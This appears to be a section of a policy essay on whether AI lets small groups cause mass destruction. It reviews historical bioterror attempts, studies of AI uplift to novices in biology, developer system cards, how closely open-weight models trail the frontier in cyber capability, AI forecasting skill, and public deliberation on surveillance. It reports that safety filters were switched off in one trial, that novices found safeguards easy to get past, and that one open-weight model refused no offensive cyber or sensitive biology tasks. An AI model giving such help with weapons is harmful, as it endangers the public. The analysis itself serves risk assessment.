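Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo for their study *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). The cult wanted to cause mass death, had plenty of money, employed trained scientists and for years faced little interference from the police, but its biological programme failed. Between 1990 and 1995 it released what it hoped were deadly biological agents several times, and nobody is known to have died from these releases. The anthrax it used was a harmless strain from an animal vaccine.

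Its chemists did better, making the nerve gas that killed just over 20 people and injured thousands in attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and Tokyo in 1995. The cult had also built a plant to make the gas by the tonne, but it never worked properly.

Aum was determined, and much of the knowledge it needed was published in books and papers. It lacked the right biological material and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily write down. Danzig and colleagues also found that Aum's rigid hierarchy helped it start its weapons programmes but distorted how it developed and assessed them. Bad collective reasoning inside the cult therefore helped protect everyone else, and an AI adviser that pointed out mistakes might have removed some of that protection.

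Al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in 1998. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who took charge of the group's biological work, recruited Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a biology degree from an American university. Sufaat spent several months in 2001 trying to cultivate anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar. The American invasion ended the work, and there is no good evidence that he ever had a deadly strain. Bin Laden also met two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists that summer, but he had no fissile material. A lack of materials and skill held Al-Qaeda back even before it lost its laboratory.

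The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins had sent them. He had worked on anthrax for decades in an army laboratory, so he had the knowledge, skill and material. He died before any trial, and in 2011 a panel of the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from. If Ivins was responsible, his intentions probably limited the death toll more than his ability did. Some letters told their readers to take penicillin and others named the disease, which suggests that the sender wasn't trying to kill as many people as possible. Anthrax also rarely spreads from person to person, which limited the damage.

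None of these attackers had the will, the skill and the right material at the same time. This fits Amodei's observation that people with the motive for mass killing tend to lack the ability. But three cases are too few to show how strong the pattern is, and all three attacks came long before anyone could ask an AI system for help.

### Novices in the laboratory

The largest test of whether AI can supply the missing skill took place near Boston in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that model making a virus, using a harmless one. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google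 DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

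So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures and succeeded at one task, growing human cells, about six days sooner.

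Other findings may explain why the effect was modest. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices couldn't tell. People who used AI more did no better at the cell task. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching somebody do it.

With the internet but no AI, about one novice in 15 completed the core tasks in roughly 156 hours of work. If five such people worked separately, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 29 per cent. Bostrom's bio-doom scenario also has a team of five, but gives them a year. Tacit knowledge therefore looks like a real but not enormous barrier. However, the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks, and didn't ask anyone to join the steps into one project. Making some virus would also not be enough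 to give an attacker a weapon.

### What forecasters made of it

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results. The median prediction was that 12 per cent would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it, so most respondents expected AI to help far more than it did.

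They also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent before they learned the trial's results and 0.2 per cent afterwards. The middle half of the first estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range.

The respondents treated laboratory skill as only one part of the danger. They put the outbreak risk at 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. This fivefold difference in success rates only about doubled their estimate of the risk, which makes sense if a lack of will and materials also holds attackers back. They expected 7 per cent of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11 per cent in 2030.

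### Better on screen than at the bench

AI helps much more when the work stays on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets related to biosecurity. With AI they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks.

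The models often scored higher on their own than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices were limiting the results. Safeguards were not much of an obstacle, as about 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information.

Both studies used AI from the middle of 2025, including Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues recount that Anthropic had put that model under stricter safeguards partly because it helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. In the Boston laboratory, it was one of several models that made no clear difference. The results don't conflict if planning and carrying out a plan are separate skills, but they don't show which would be the obstacle for a real attacker.

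In their review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) conclude that physical work remains a substantial barrier. They also cite a dissenting analysis, according to which people overstate the importance of tacit knowledge and current models can accurately guide a user through recreating a live virus. Even with accurate guidance, a novice may fail, and the Boston trial measured whether novices succeeded.

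Automation could lower the skill barrier. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which a laboratory robot assembled DNA correctly by following instructions that an AI model wrote. Somebody who could hire or buy such a system would need less manual skill, but they would still need materials, and suppliers that screen DNA orders might refuse to sell to them. As of September 2026, no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen that researchers then made and tested.

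The review also warns against treating all attackers alike. A lone novice can get information from a chatbot but still has to do the work. A group can pool its members' skills, and an insider already has access that no chatbot could provide. Aum, a group, would probably have gained more from AI than Ivins, an insider who hardly needed it.

### What the developers report

AI companies test their models before release, and these tests cover newer systems than the academic trials do. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, includes a trial in which people wrote laboratory plans. *Section 2*, a set of online notes on that card, gives an average score of 0.27 for people without AI and 0.68 for those with the most capable version of the assistant. Plans written with that version still contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for those written with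 an earlier Claude model.

By September, Anthropic was treating Claude Mythos 5.1 as able to give people with a basic technical education significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. It called this a cautious assumption because it couldn't say with full confidence whether the model had reached that level. It judged that the model could not replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

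Biologists who tested the model gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for usefulness, meaning that it saved experts meaningful time. Two chemists rated it equal to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it zero. Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them into their work. This resembles what happened in the Boston laboratory, although the model here was much better.

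Anthropic had PhD biologists, each working with an expert in using AI, devise ways to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general biologists, and seven of the nine participants who answered said the task would have been impossible without the AI model. If AI lets a competent biologist do a specialist's work, many more people could be a danger, although PhD biologists are far from novices.

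OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) similarly treats the GPT-5.6 models as High capability for biological and chemical risk, and Notebookcheck reports that their successor, GPT-6 Astra, stayed at the same level. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the strongest GPT-5.6 model outscored every other system SecureBio had evaluated on three of its four tests of biological knowledge.

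None of this replaces another laboratory trial. Reflection, an AI company, compared how well its own model and the Chinese model Kimi K3 helped novices plan an attack with a single pathogen. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the result was not statistically significant and that the company's laboratory trials are at an early stage. In an outside review of Anthropic's findings, MCNAIR asked for more tests with human participants and for independent risk assessments. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, notes that in-depth studies often don't fit commercial release cycles. The Boston results appeared in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and by December the models it tested were several generations old.

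### Watching attack skills spread

Researchers can measure how many months a dangerous skill takes to spread once AI has it by studying cyber attack, because they can test that skill safely. Developers usually keep the most capable models on their own servers, where they can refuse requests and ban users. Anybody can download, run and modify an open-weight model.

According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capability. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, a US government testing centre, described one of the same models, GLM-5.2, as significantly less capable than the strongest closed American systems. Models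 improve so quickly that this is consistent with a gap of a few months.

OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability. If open-weight models stay as far behind the leading models as they are now, one with comparable skills could be free to download around the spring of 2027, and nobody could then enforce its safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or sensitive biology tasks that researchers set. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the leading models in biology too, so biological know-how seems to be spreading about as fast as cyber skills.

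Defenders have the same tools, and so far they have kept civilization running. They use AI to find flaws and rush to fix them before attackers can exploit them. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration within days of one another. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), quoted the US government as saying it had "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, but noted that hurried patching can itself cause glitches.

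Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI found that an open-weight model could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Szilard has a similar problem in the easy nukes story, where any precaution risks revealing the secret. The software problem is milder because the update usually reaches users within days or weeks, and then the attack stops working.

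### Patching software and patching bodies

Software is easy to repair because it is easy to copy. Engineers can send a fix to a billion devices at almost no cost, and withdraw it if it causes trouble. But owners still have to install it. In May 2017, two months after Microsoft issued a patch, the WannaCry attack hit more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals.

Vaccinating people against a new virus takes much longer than designing the vaccine. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. Britain gave the first dose of a fully tested vaccine outside a trial in December, about 11 months after the genome appeared, by which time more than 1.5 million people had died. Researchers had to test the vaccine on thousands of volunteers first, because doctors can't remove a bad vaccine from a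 patient who has already had it. Factories also had to make the doses, and somebody had to inject each person.

If nothing slowed it, a disease that doubled every week could spread from one person to all of humanity in 33 weeks, less than those 11 months. AI might design vaccines faster, but design was already the fastest step. Human bodies have one advantage over computers, because their immune systems adapt by themselves and vary from person to person, whereas millions of computers may share an identical flaw. That variation helps explain why almost every plague leaves some survivors, but it wouldn't keep deaths below Bostrom's 15 per cent.

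So the fact that society is coping with AI-assisted hacking is poor evidence that it would cope if skill in biology spread the same way. A cyber attack would also have to do far more damage than any so far to count as devastation in Bostrom's sense.

### Open, near or remote

Civilization's survival is the best evidence that no Type-1 vulnerability has been open for long. Bostrom expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years in the bio-doom scenario. If that means a 30 per cent chance each year, civilization would have less than a 3 per cent chance of surviving ten years. Its survival so far can't show whether such a vulnerability opened last month or will open next year.

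The forecasts are also evidence against a vulnerability that exists now or will soon. The respondents put the risk of a very large outbreak in 2028 at 0.2 per cent, and they could hardly have gone so low if they had expected a vulnerability by then. An outbreak that devastated civilization would also have to kill about 12,000 times as many people as their threshold for a very large outbreak. But they made these estimates after learning how little the AI of 2025 had helped novices, so the estimates may already be out of date.

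The historical record is less comforting about the future, because it shows that some groups are willing to attempt mass destruction. Aum and Al-Qaeda both sought biological weapons between 1990 and 2001. At that rate, the chance that at least one such group appears in any given decade is about 80 per cent. Two cases give only a very rough rate, but they suggest that somebody would try before long if skill and materials stopped being obstacles.

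In biology, small groups don't yet seem able to cause mass destruction, but they may be close. Novices with AI can already plan far better than they could without it, and the evidence that they still fail at lab work comes from older models and has wide error margins. If a company's newest model did get novices past that barrier, an open-weight model might do the same about half a year later, judging by the record in cyber capability.

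These studies all concern dangers that people already know about, so they don't help with a recipe for ruin that nobody has thought of.

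## Whether AI gives warning in time and whether anyone acts on it

Somebody would have to notice such a recipe before an attacker did, and governments would then have to respond quickly. AI has become very good at forecasting in the past year, but a useful warning also takes other skills, which are harder to test and which AI has not been shown to have.

Ordinary forecasting means putting a probability on a dated event, such as whether a country will hold an election by June. Anticipating an unknown technology is harder, because somebody has to think of the question before anyone can answer it. Judging very small probabilities is a separate problem. A government deciding how much surveillance to accept would want to know whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, and forecasters get almost no practice at telling the two apart.

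### Scoring a forecast

Most comparisons between forecasters use the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives a ceasefire by the end of June an 80 per cent chance scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if it happens and 0.8², or 0.64, if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

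The Brier score gives very little weight to mistakes about rare events. If the true chance of an event is 1 in 1,000 and a forecaster says 1 in 100, this tenfold error worsens the expected score by 0.000081. Saying 60 per cent when the true chance is 40 per cent worsens it by 0.04, about 500 times as much. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that no amount of skill at forecasting very rare events can make up for weakness on events with probabilities around 40 to 60 per cent. It recommends also reporting a logarithmic score, which would reduce the ratio in this example from about 500 to about 12.

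No scoring rule can make up for missing data, though. To show that events a forecaster calls one in a thousand are rarer than 1 in 100, a tester would need about 300 such forecasts, even if none of the events happened. Showing that they are rarer than 1 in 500 would take about 1,500. Testers can collect that many forecasts about bankruptcies or sporting upsets, but not about technologies devastating civilization. And a forecaster who is reliable about bankruptcies may be unreliable about weapons. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about the arrival of human-level AI, another one-time event with no resolved forecasts to check.

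A long period without catastrophe is also only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 a year, civilization has a 90 per cent chance of getting through a century. If it is 1 in 100 a year, the chance is 37 per cent. So a century without disaster would favour the lower estimate by only about 2.5 to 1.

People's judgments of tiny probabilities are also unstable. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post by the organisers of a tournament on threats to humanity, says that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, then overrate it once somebody asks them to think about it. In a discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one of the organisers' colleagues says the team was surprised by how much the question's wording changed the public's answers. An AI forecaster might be more consistent, but nobody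 could check whether its estimates were accurate.

### AI against the best human forecasters

The record is much better on events with specific dates, and it has changed quickly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions in the 1980s and found that they were hardly better than chance. He later identified a small group with real skill, whom he called superforecasters. His Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares superforecasters with AI.

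*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported in October 2025 that superforecasters were still ahead of AI. The statistician Nate Silver had recently guessed that AI would take 10 to 15 years to catch up. About nine months later, in July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets.

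Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the later figures on an index where always forecasting 50 per cent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. A score of 68.9 is equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097. On the index, both superforecasters and the best AI systems are closer to guessing than to perfect foresight.

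Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity between AI systems and superforecasters. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objections are specific. The superforecasters on ForecastBench gave their answers in July 2024, mostly working alone, and today's AI systems are answering different questions. The Institute adjusts for this but admits that the adjustment gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* also notes that the questions resolved so far skew towards the shortest horizons.

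Tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus avoid the problem of the old baseline, because ten professional forecasters and the AI bots answer the same questions and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus reports the average difference in performance between the professionals and a team of the ten best bots. Zero would mean they did equally well.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
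|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the professionals' lead is far too small to be statistically significant. Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large wins on Metaculus as evidence in favor of human forecasters, but that evidence is now out of date. The best individuals are still human, though only four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the top ten, at −12.08, so making a crowd bigger doesn't help if the extra members are weak.

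In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says he now thinks they are close, though he has been working with one of the companies that build them. He thinks this is because AI does in half an hour the research that would take him a week, and can base almost every part of a forecast on how often similar things have happened before.

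That explanation is less encouraging for black balls, since nothing similar has happened before. Good Judgment also objected that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, and nobody has established how far the best current systems depend on other people's estimates. An AI that mostly repeats the market is useful for predicting interest rates, but there is no market forecast of an unknown weapon for it to repeat.

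Policy also depends on conditional questions, such as how much the risk would fall if governments licensed a certain machine. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such questions about a year ago, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers there think it has improved but is still behind the best humans. They are now testing it on a computer strategy game because, unlike with a pandemic, they can replay a game from the same point with one thing changed and see what difference it made.

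### Questions nobody has asked

Each question in these tournaments came from a person or program that had already identified what to ask about. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, an essay by a forecaster, warns that the right hypothesis may be one nobody is considering. Its example is Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian mercenary leader who marched his troops towards Moscow in 2023 and then turned back. The forecaster foresaw neither the revolt nor the retreat. This problem is worse with deliberate attackers, because guarding against the expected weapon encourages them to choose a different one.

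AI is the best recent test of whether people can foresee a technology, since thousands of experts have been watching it closely and publishing forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

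Todd, who forecast faster progress than most, expected AI to score 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but it reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, around 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. Alexander recalls that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters both gave a 5 per cent chance of AI solving one within the year.

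This is a bad sign for anyone relying on foresight to spot a black ball. A government deciding in 2024 which AI forecasts to believe would reasonably have preferred superforecasters with a proven record to executives with something to sell, but the executives were closer to the truth. However, this is one technology over a short period, and Alexander mentions experts who don't think forecasters have any special difficulty with AI. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that some people have predicted AI's capabilities very well simply by taking steady trends seriously, but have done much worse on politics, geopolitics and culture. An easily weaponized technology may have no trend to extend, and how governments would react to it is a political question.

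Spotting a danger is also closer to research than to answering a forecasting question, because someone has to see that an ordinary-looking result matters. De Neufville notes that AI agents sometimes miss connections that other forecasters would make and are sometimes too confident in their reasoning. He adds that people have the same faults and that developers can probably overcome them in AI. But a warning system would have to make those connections, and an overconfident AI reviewer might dismiss the lone specialist who had seen the danger.

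People disagree about whether such weaknesses will last. Some expect AI to keep lagging in strategy, philosophy and social science, where nobody can check its answers as quickly as in mathematics. Others think the faults are ordinary shortcomings in general reasoning that developers are already fixing. Forecasting gives some support to the second view, because AI has caught up there even though answers take weeks or months to arrive. But a forecasting question eventually gets an answer, and developers can train AI on thousands of old ones. Todd had expected AI to show a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. He was wrong about mathematics, though a proof checker can confirm new insights in that field.

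### Four months of argument

Even when people know which danger to worry about, they may disagree about how likely it is. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and offered them rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

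The median specialist gave a 20 per cent chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9 per cent. For human extinction, the figures were 6 per cent and 1 per cent. The category closest to Bostrom's bio-doom was a catastrophe caused by an engineered pathogen, which specialists put at 3 per cent and superforecasters at 0.8 per cent.

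Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They find this puzzling if participants were seeking only the truth, but less puzzling if people look for confirmation of their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's nearer-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall, so the results so far don't show which group to trust.

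The disagreement between specialists and superforecasters is large enough to reverse a decision about surveillance. Suppose a surveillance system would halve the risk from engineered pathogens but had a 1 per cent chance of leading to lasting tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the system is worth building on the specialists' estimate, because it removes 1.5 percentage points of risk, but not on the superforecasters' estimate, because it removes only 0.4.

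This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that better deliberation would produce an agreed warning, because the participants were well informed and motivated and had plenty of time. Such exercises can still be useful. Harford cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes showing that taking part in forecasting tournaments makes people less politically polarised. The organisers of the existential-risk tournament also sensibly plan to have opponents in the next one agree in advance which nearer-term events would change their minds. AI could help by searching for such events, but it can't make them happen sooner.

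### Ozone and masks

A warning that everybody accepts still has to lead to action. The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in a paper that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. In May 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. A NASA satellite had recorded the same loss, but its software had flagged the very low readings as possible errors. Governments signed the protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989.

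The Montreal Protocol was signed 13 years after scientists warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. Good AI might have shortened the 11 years between the theory and the discovery of the ozone hole, perhaps by investigating the strange satellite readings. But it then took another 43 months to negotiate the rules and bring them into force, even though the evidence was strong, there were few manufacturers and substitutes were on the way. It also helped that explaining the danger didn't give anyone a weapon. The first version only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and rich countries didn't stop producing them until 1996.

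Governments had as much warning about a pandemic, but the result was much worse. In November 2005 President George W. Bush announced a national strategy for pandemic influenza and said that it would be too late to prepare once a pandemic began. The United States gave out about 85 million N95 masks from its stockpile during the 2009 swine flu pandemic and never properly replaced them. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent panel set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. Covid-19 appeared three months later. The American stockpile then held about 12 million N95 masks, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion.

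Governments were slow to act even after the COVID-19 outbreak began. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and an independent panel that reviewed the response called February "a lost month". If infections double every week, a 29-day delay multiplies them by about 18. The organisation's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but they postponed an annex that had to be settled before countries could sign.

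| Warning | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Paper on CFCs, June 1974 | Montreal Protocol signed, September 1987 | 13 years |
| Ozone hole reported, May 1985 | Protocol in force, January 1989 | 43 months |
| Flu strategy, November 2005 | Mask stockpile still nearly empty, early 2020 | Over 14 years |
| Covid-19 emergency declared, January 2020 | Pandemic agreement adopted, May 2025 | Over 5 years |
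| Bostrom's blogger scenario | None yet | Hours or days available |

Officials had a forecast in every pandemic case, so more accurate probabilities would have added little. *bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, by someone whose job is to think about the future for decision-makers, argues the same about AI forecasting in general. De Neufville thinks the main difficulty is that a single probability doesn't explain why something is likely or what would change it. AI can answer those follow-up questions cheaply, which may be more useful than a slightly more accurate probability. Harford adds that scenario planning is valuable partly because officials and experts work through the possibilities together, which they don't do if they just ask a machine for the result.

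People also ignore forecasts they dislike. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty slowing down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. Their estimates were 1 per cent and 2.2 per cent. Alexander, whose own movement had put a great deal of money into getting such a treaty, decided that the systems were not good at this kind of question. He admitted that this looked bad in an essay about other people's reluctance to trust them. He may well have been right about the systems' limits, but any minister could give the same reason for dismissing an unwelcome warning.

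### What could happen within hours

In Bostrom's blogger scenario, the recipe is public a week after the laboratory's paper. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the CFC paper. No improvement in collective reasoning is likely to cut that delay to a week, which is why Bostrom wants the capacity built in advance.

AI could provide some of the missing warning time by reading papers on the day they come out. One AI forecast cost Alexander $8 and took five minutes. At that price, forecasts for all of the roughly three million scientific papers published each year would cost $24 million, which is trivial compared with the cost of monitoring people. If the system flagged one paper in a thousand, experts would have 3,000 a year to review. It would miss recipes worked out in private, and it might also miss some published ones, because AI forecasters sometimes overlook connections.

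An early warning would then need a response that was ready. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* suggests that funders make conditional promises, for example to release $100 million once a trusted forecast puts the chance of a billion-dollar AI-enabled cyberattack above 5 per cent. People who think the threat is imaginary can agree to this, since they expect never to pay. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about 19 of every 20 triggers at 5 per cent would be false alarms. That rate is acceptable for sending masks to hospitals but not for shutting a country's laboratories. The essay also warns that people can use forecasts as propaganda, by asking leading questions or choosing sympathetic forecasters, and people would be tempted to manipulate a forecast that released money or emergency powers.

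When a recipe for a weapon is published, the useful commitments would come from the few companies that can act the same day. DNA suppliers could agree in advance to hold orders for a sequence, and AI companies to stop answering questions about it, as soon as a designated expert body asks. Both could happen within hours, without new laws or more surveillance of the public. But anyone with an open-weight model could still ask it, and no supplier could stop someone from building a weapon that needs only glass, metal and a battery.

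## Whether deliberation restrains security powers in practice

A government that prepares its response to a dangerous technology in advance has time to ask the public about it. Habermas and Estlund explain why asking could make a measure legitimate. There is some evidence on whether asking also changes the measure, from studies in which researchers brought ordinary citizens together for a day or more to think about surveillance.

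### A day in Birmingham

The largest exercise of this kind was SurPRISE, a research project that the EU funded from 2012 to 2015. Its *Final publishable summary report* describes day-long "citizen summits" with about 2,000 people in nine European countries. Each summit covered two of three technologies: smart CCTV (which matches camera images against a database), deep packet inspection (which reads the content of internet traffic) and smartphone location tracking. The organisers posted everyone a booklet of about 40 pages in advance. At the summit they showed a seven-minute film on each technology, in which experts with different interests argued for and against it. People then talked in small groups, answered about a hundred questions on keypads and wrote recommendations for policymakers.

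Two of the summits took place in Birmingham, where a dense network of number-plate cameras in a mainly Muslim area had caused a public outcry in 2010. *Developing the Citizen Summit Method* (Dibb, Ball and Degli Esposti, 2025) reports the views of the 214 participants, whom a market research company recruited to match the national population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and occupation.

By the end of the day, 30 per cent said they had become more negative about surveillance technologies and 15 per cent more positive. That is about 64 people against 32, a gap that chance alone would produce only about once in a thousand times. Concern about personal privacy rose from 35 to 69 per cent. Yet 90 per cent believed that the technologies help national security, so most people had become more worried without rejecting surveillance. They also judged the two technologies quite differently:

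| Share of participants who agreed | Smart CCTV | Deep packet inspection |
|---|---|---|
| It is an effective security tool | 77% | 57% |
| It improves national security | 80% | 66% |
| Its level of intrusion is justified | 68% | 46% |
| The agencies that use it are trustworthy | 30% | 31% |
| Those agencies do not abuse their power | 16% | 12% |

Across the nine countries, people's support for a technology depended heavily on whether they trusted the agencies. They found blanket surveillance much less acceptable than surveillance of specific targets. How threatened they felt made little difference, which is some evidence against Bostrom's expectation that a frightened public would accept almost anything. But the participants had ordinary crime and terrorism in mind, and nobody asked them about a weapon that could destroy a city.

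The researchers compared the same people before and after, so they can't separate the effect of discussion from that of spending a day answering questions about privacy. They also chose the topics and wrote the materials. Dibb and colleagues admit the method is still closer to consultation than to full participation.

With help from experts, SurPRISE turned the citizens' proposals into 16 recommendations, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research results. They included testing each surveillance measure case by case, collecting less data, punishing abuse and protecting whistleblowers. In describing the project's impact, the final report lists a software tool for running similar meetings, publications and talks with officials, but no changes to the law. In 2016 the EU adopted a strict data protection law that included some of what the citizens wanted, but the European Commission had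 proposed it in January 2012, a month before SurPRISE began.

### Sixty hours on facial recognition

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, ran a longer exercise with fewer people. In 2020, 50 people from the Bristol and Manchester areas spent 60 hours in workshops on technologies that identify people by their faces, voices or fingerprints (Peppin, 2021, *The Citizens’ Biometrics Council*). They questioned police strategists, developers, regulators and campaigners. The institute also held separate workshops with people from ethnic minorities, LGBTQI+ people and disabled people, because these technologies often affect them more.

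Council members wanted a law that defined acceptable uses and an independent regulator with real powers. Some wanted no large-scale use until the law was in place. They had mixed views on crime prevention and accepted that national security might require compromises. The organisers didn't press for a consensus, and some recommendations conflict. One group asked for 99 per cent accuracy in police use, while another insisted on 100 per cent.

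Neither figure is a good standard. No facial recognition system is always right, and 99 per cent is much worse than it sounds. Suppose it means that the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent people, and a camera scans 50,000 passers-by, five of whom are wanted. The software would flag about 500 innocent people, or 100 for each wanted person. The council's members thought hard for 60 hours, but they would probably have changed this recommendation if they had spent an hour on the arithmetic of rare events.

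The government took more than five years to propose a law like the one the council members wanted. The data regulator consulted them again in November 2022. Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute questions legality of facial recognition in UK* reported that Britain still had only a patchwork of rules on biometrics in May 2025. The Home Office announced its plans in November 2026 in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*. Under these plans, police could use live facial recognition only where they believe wanted people might be present. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules.

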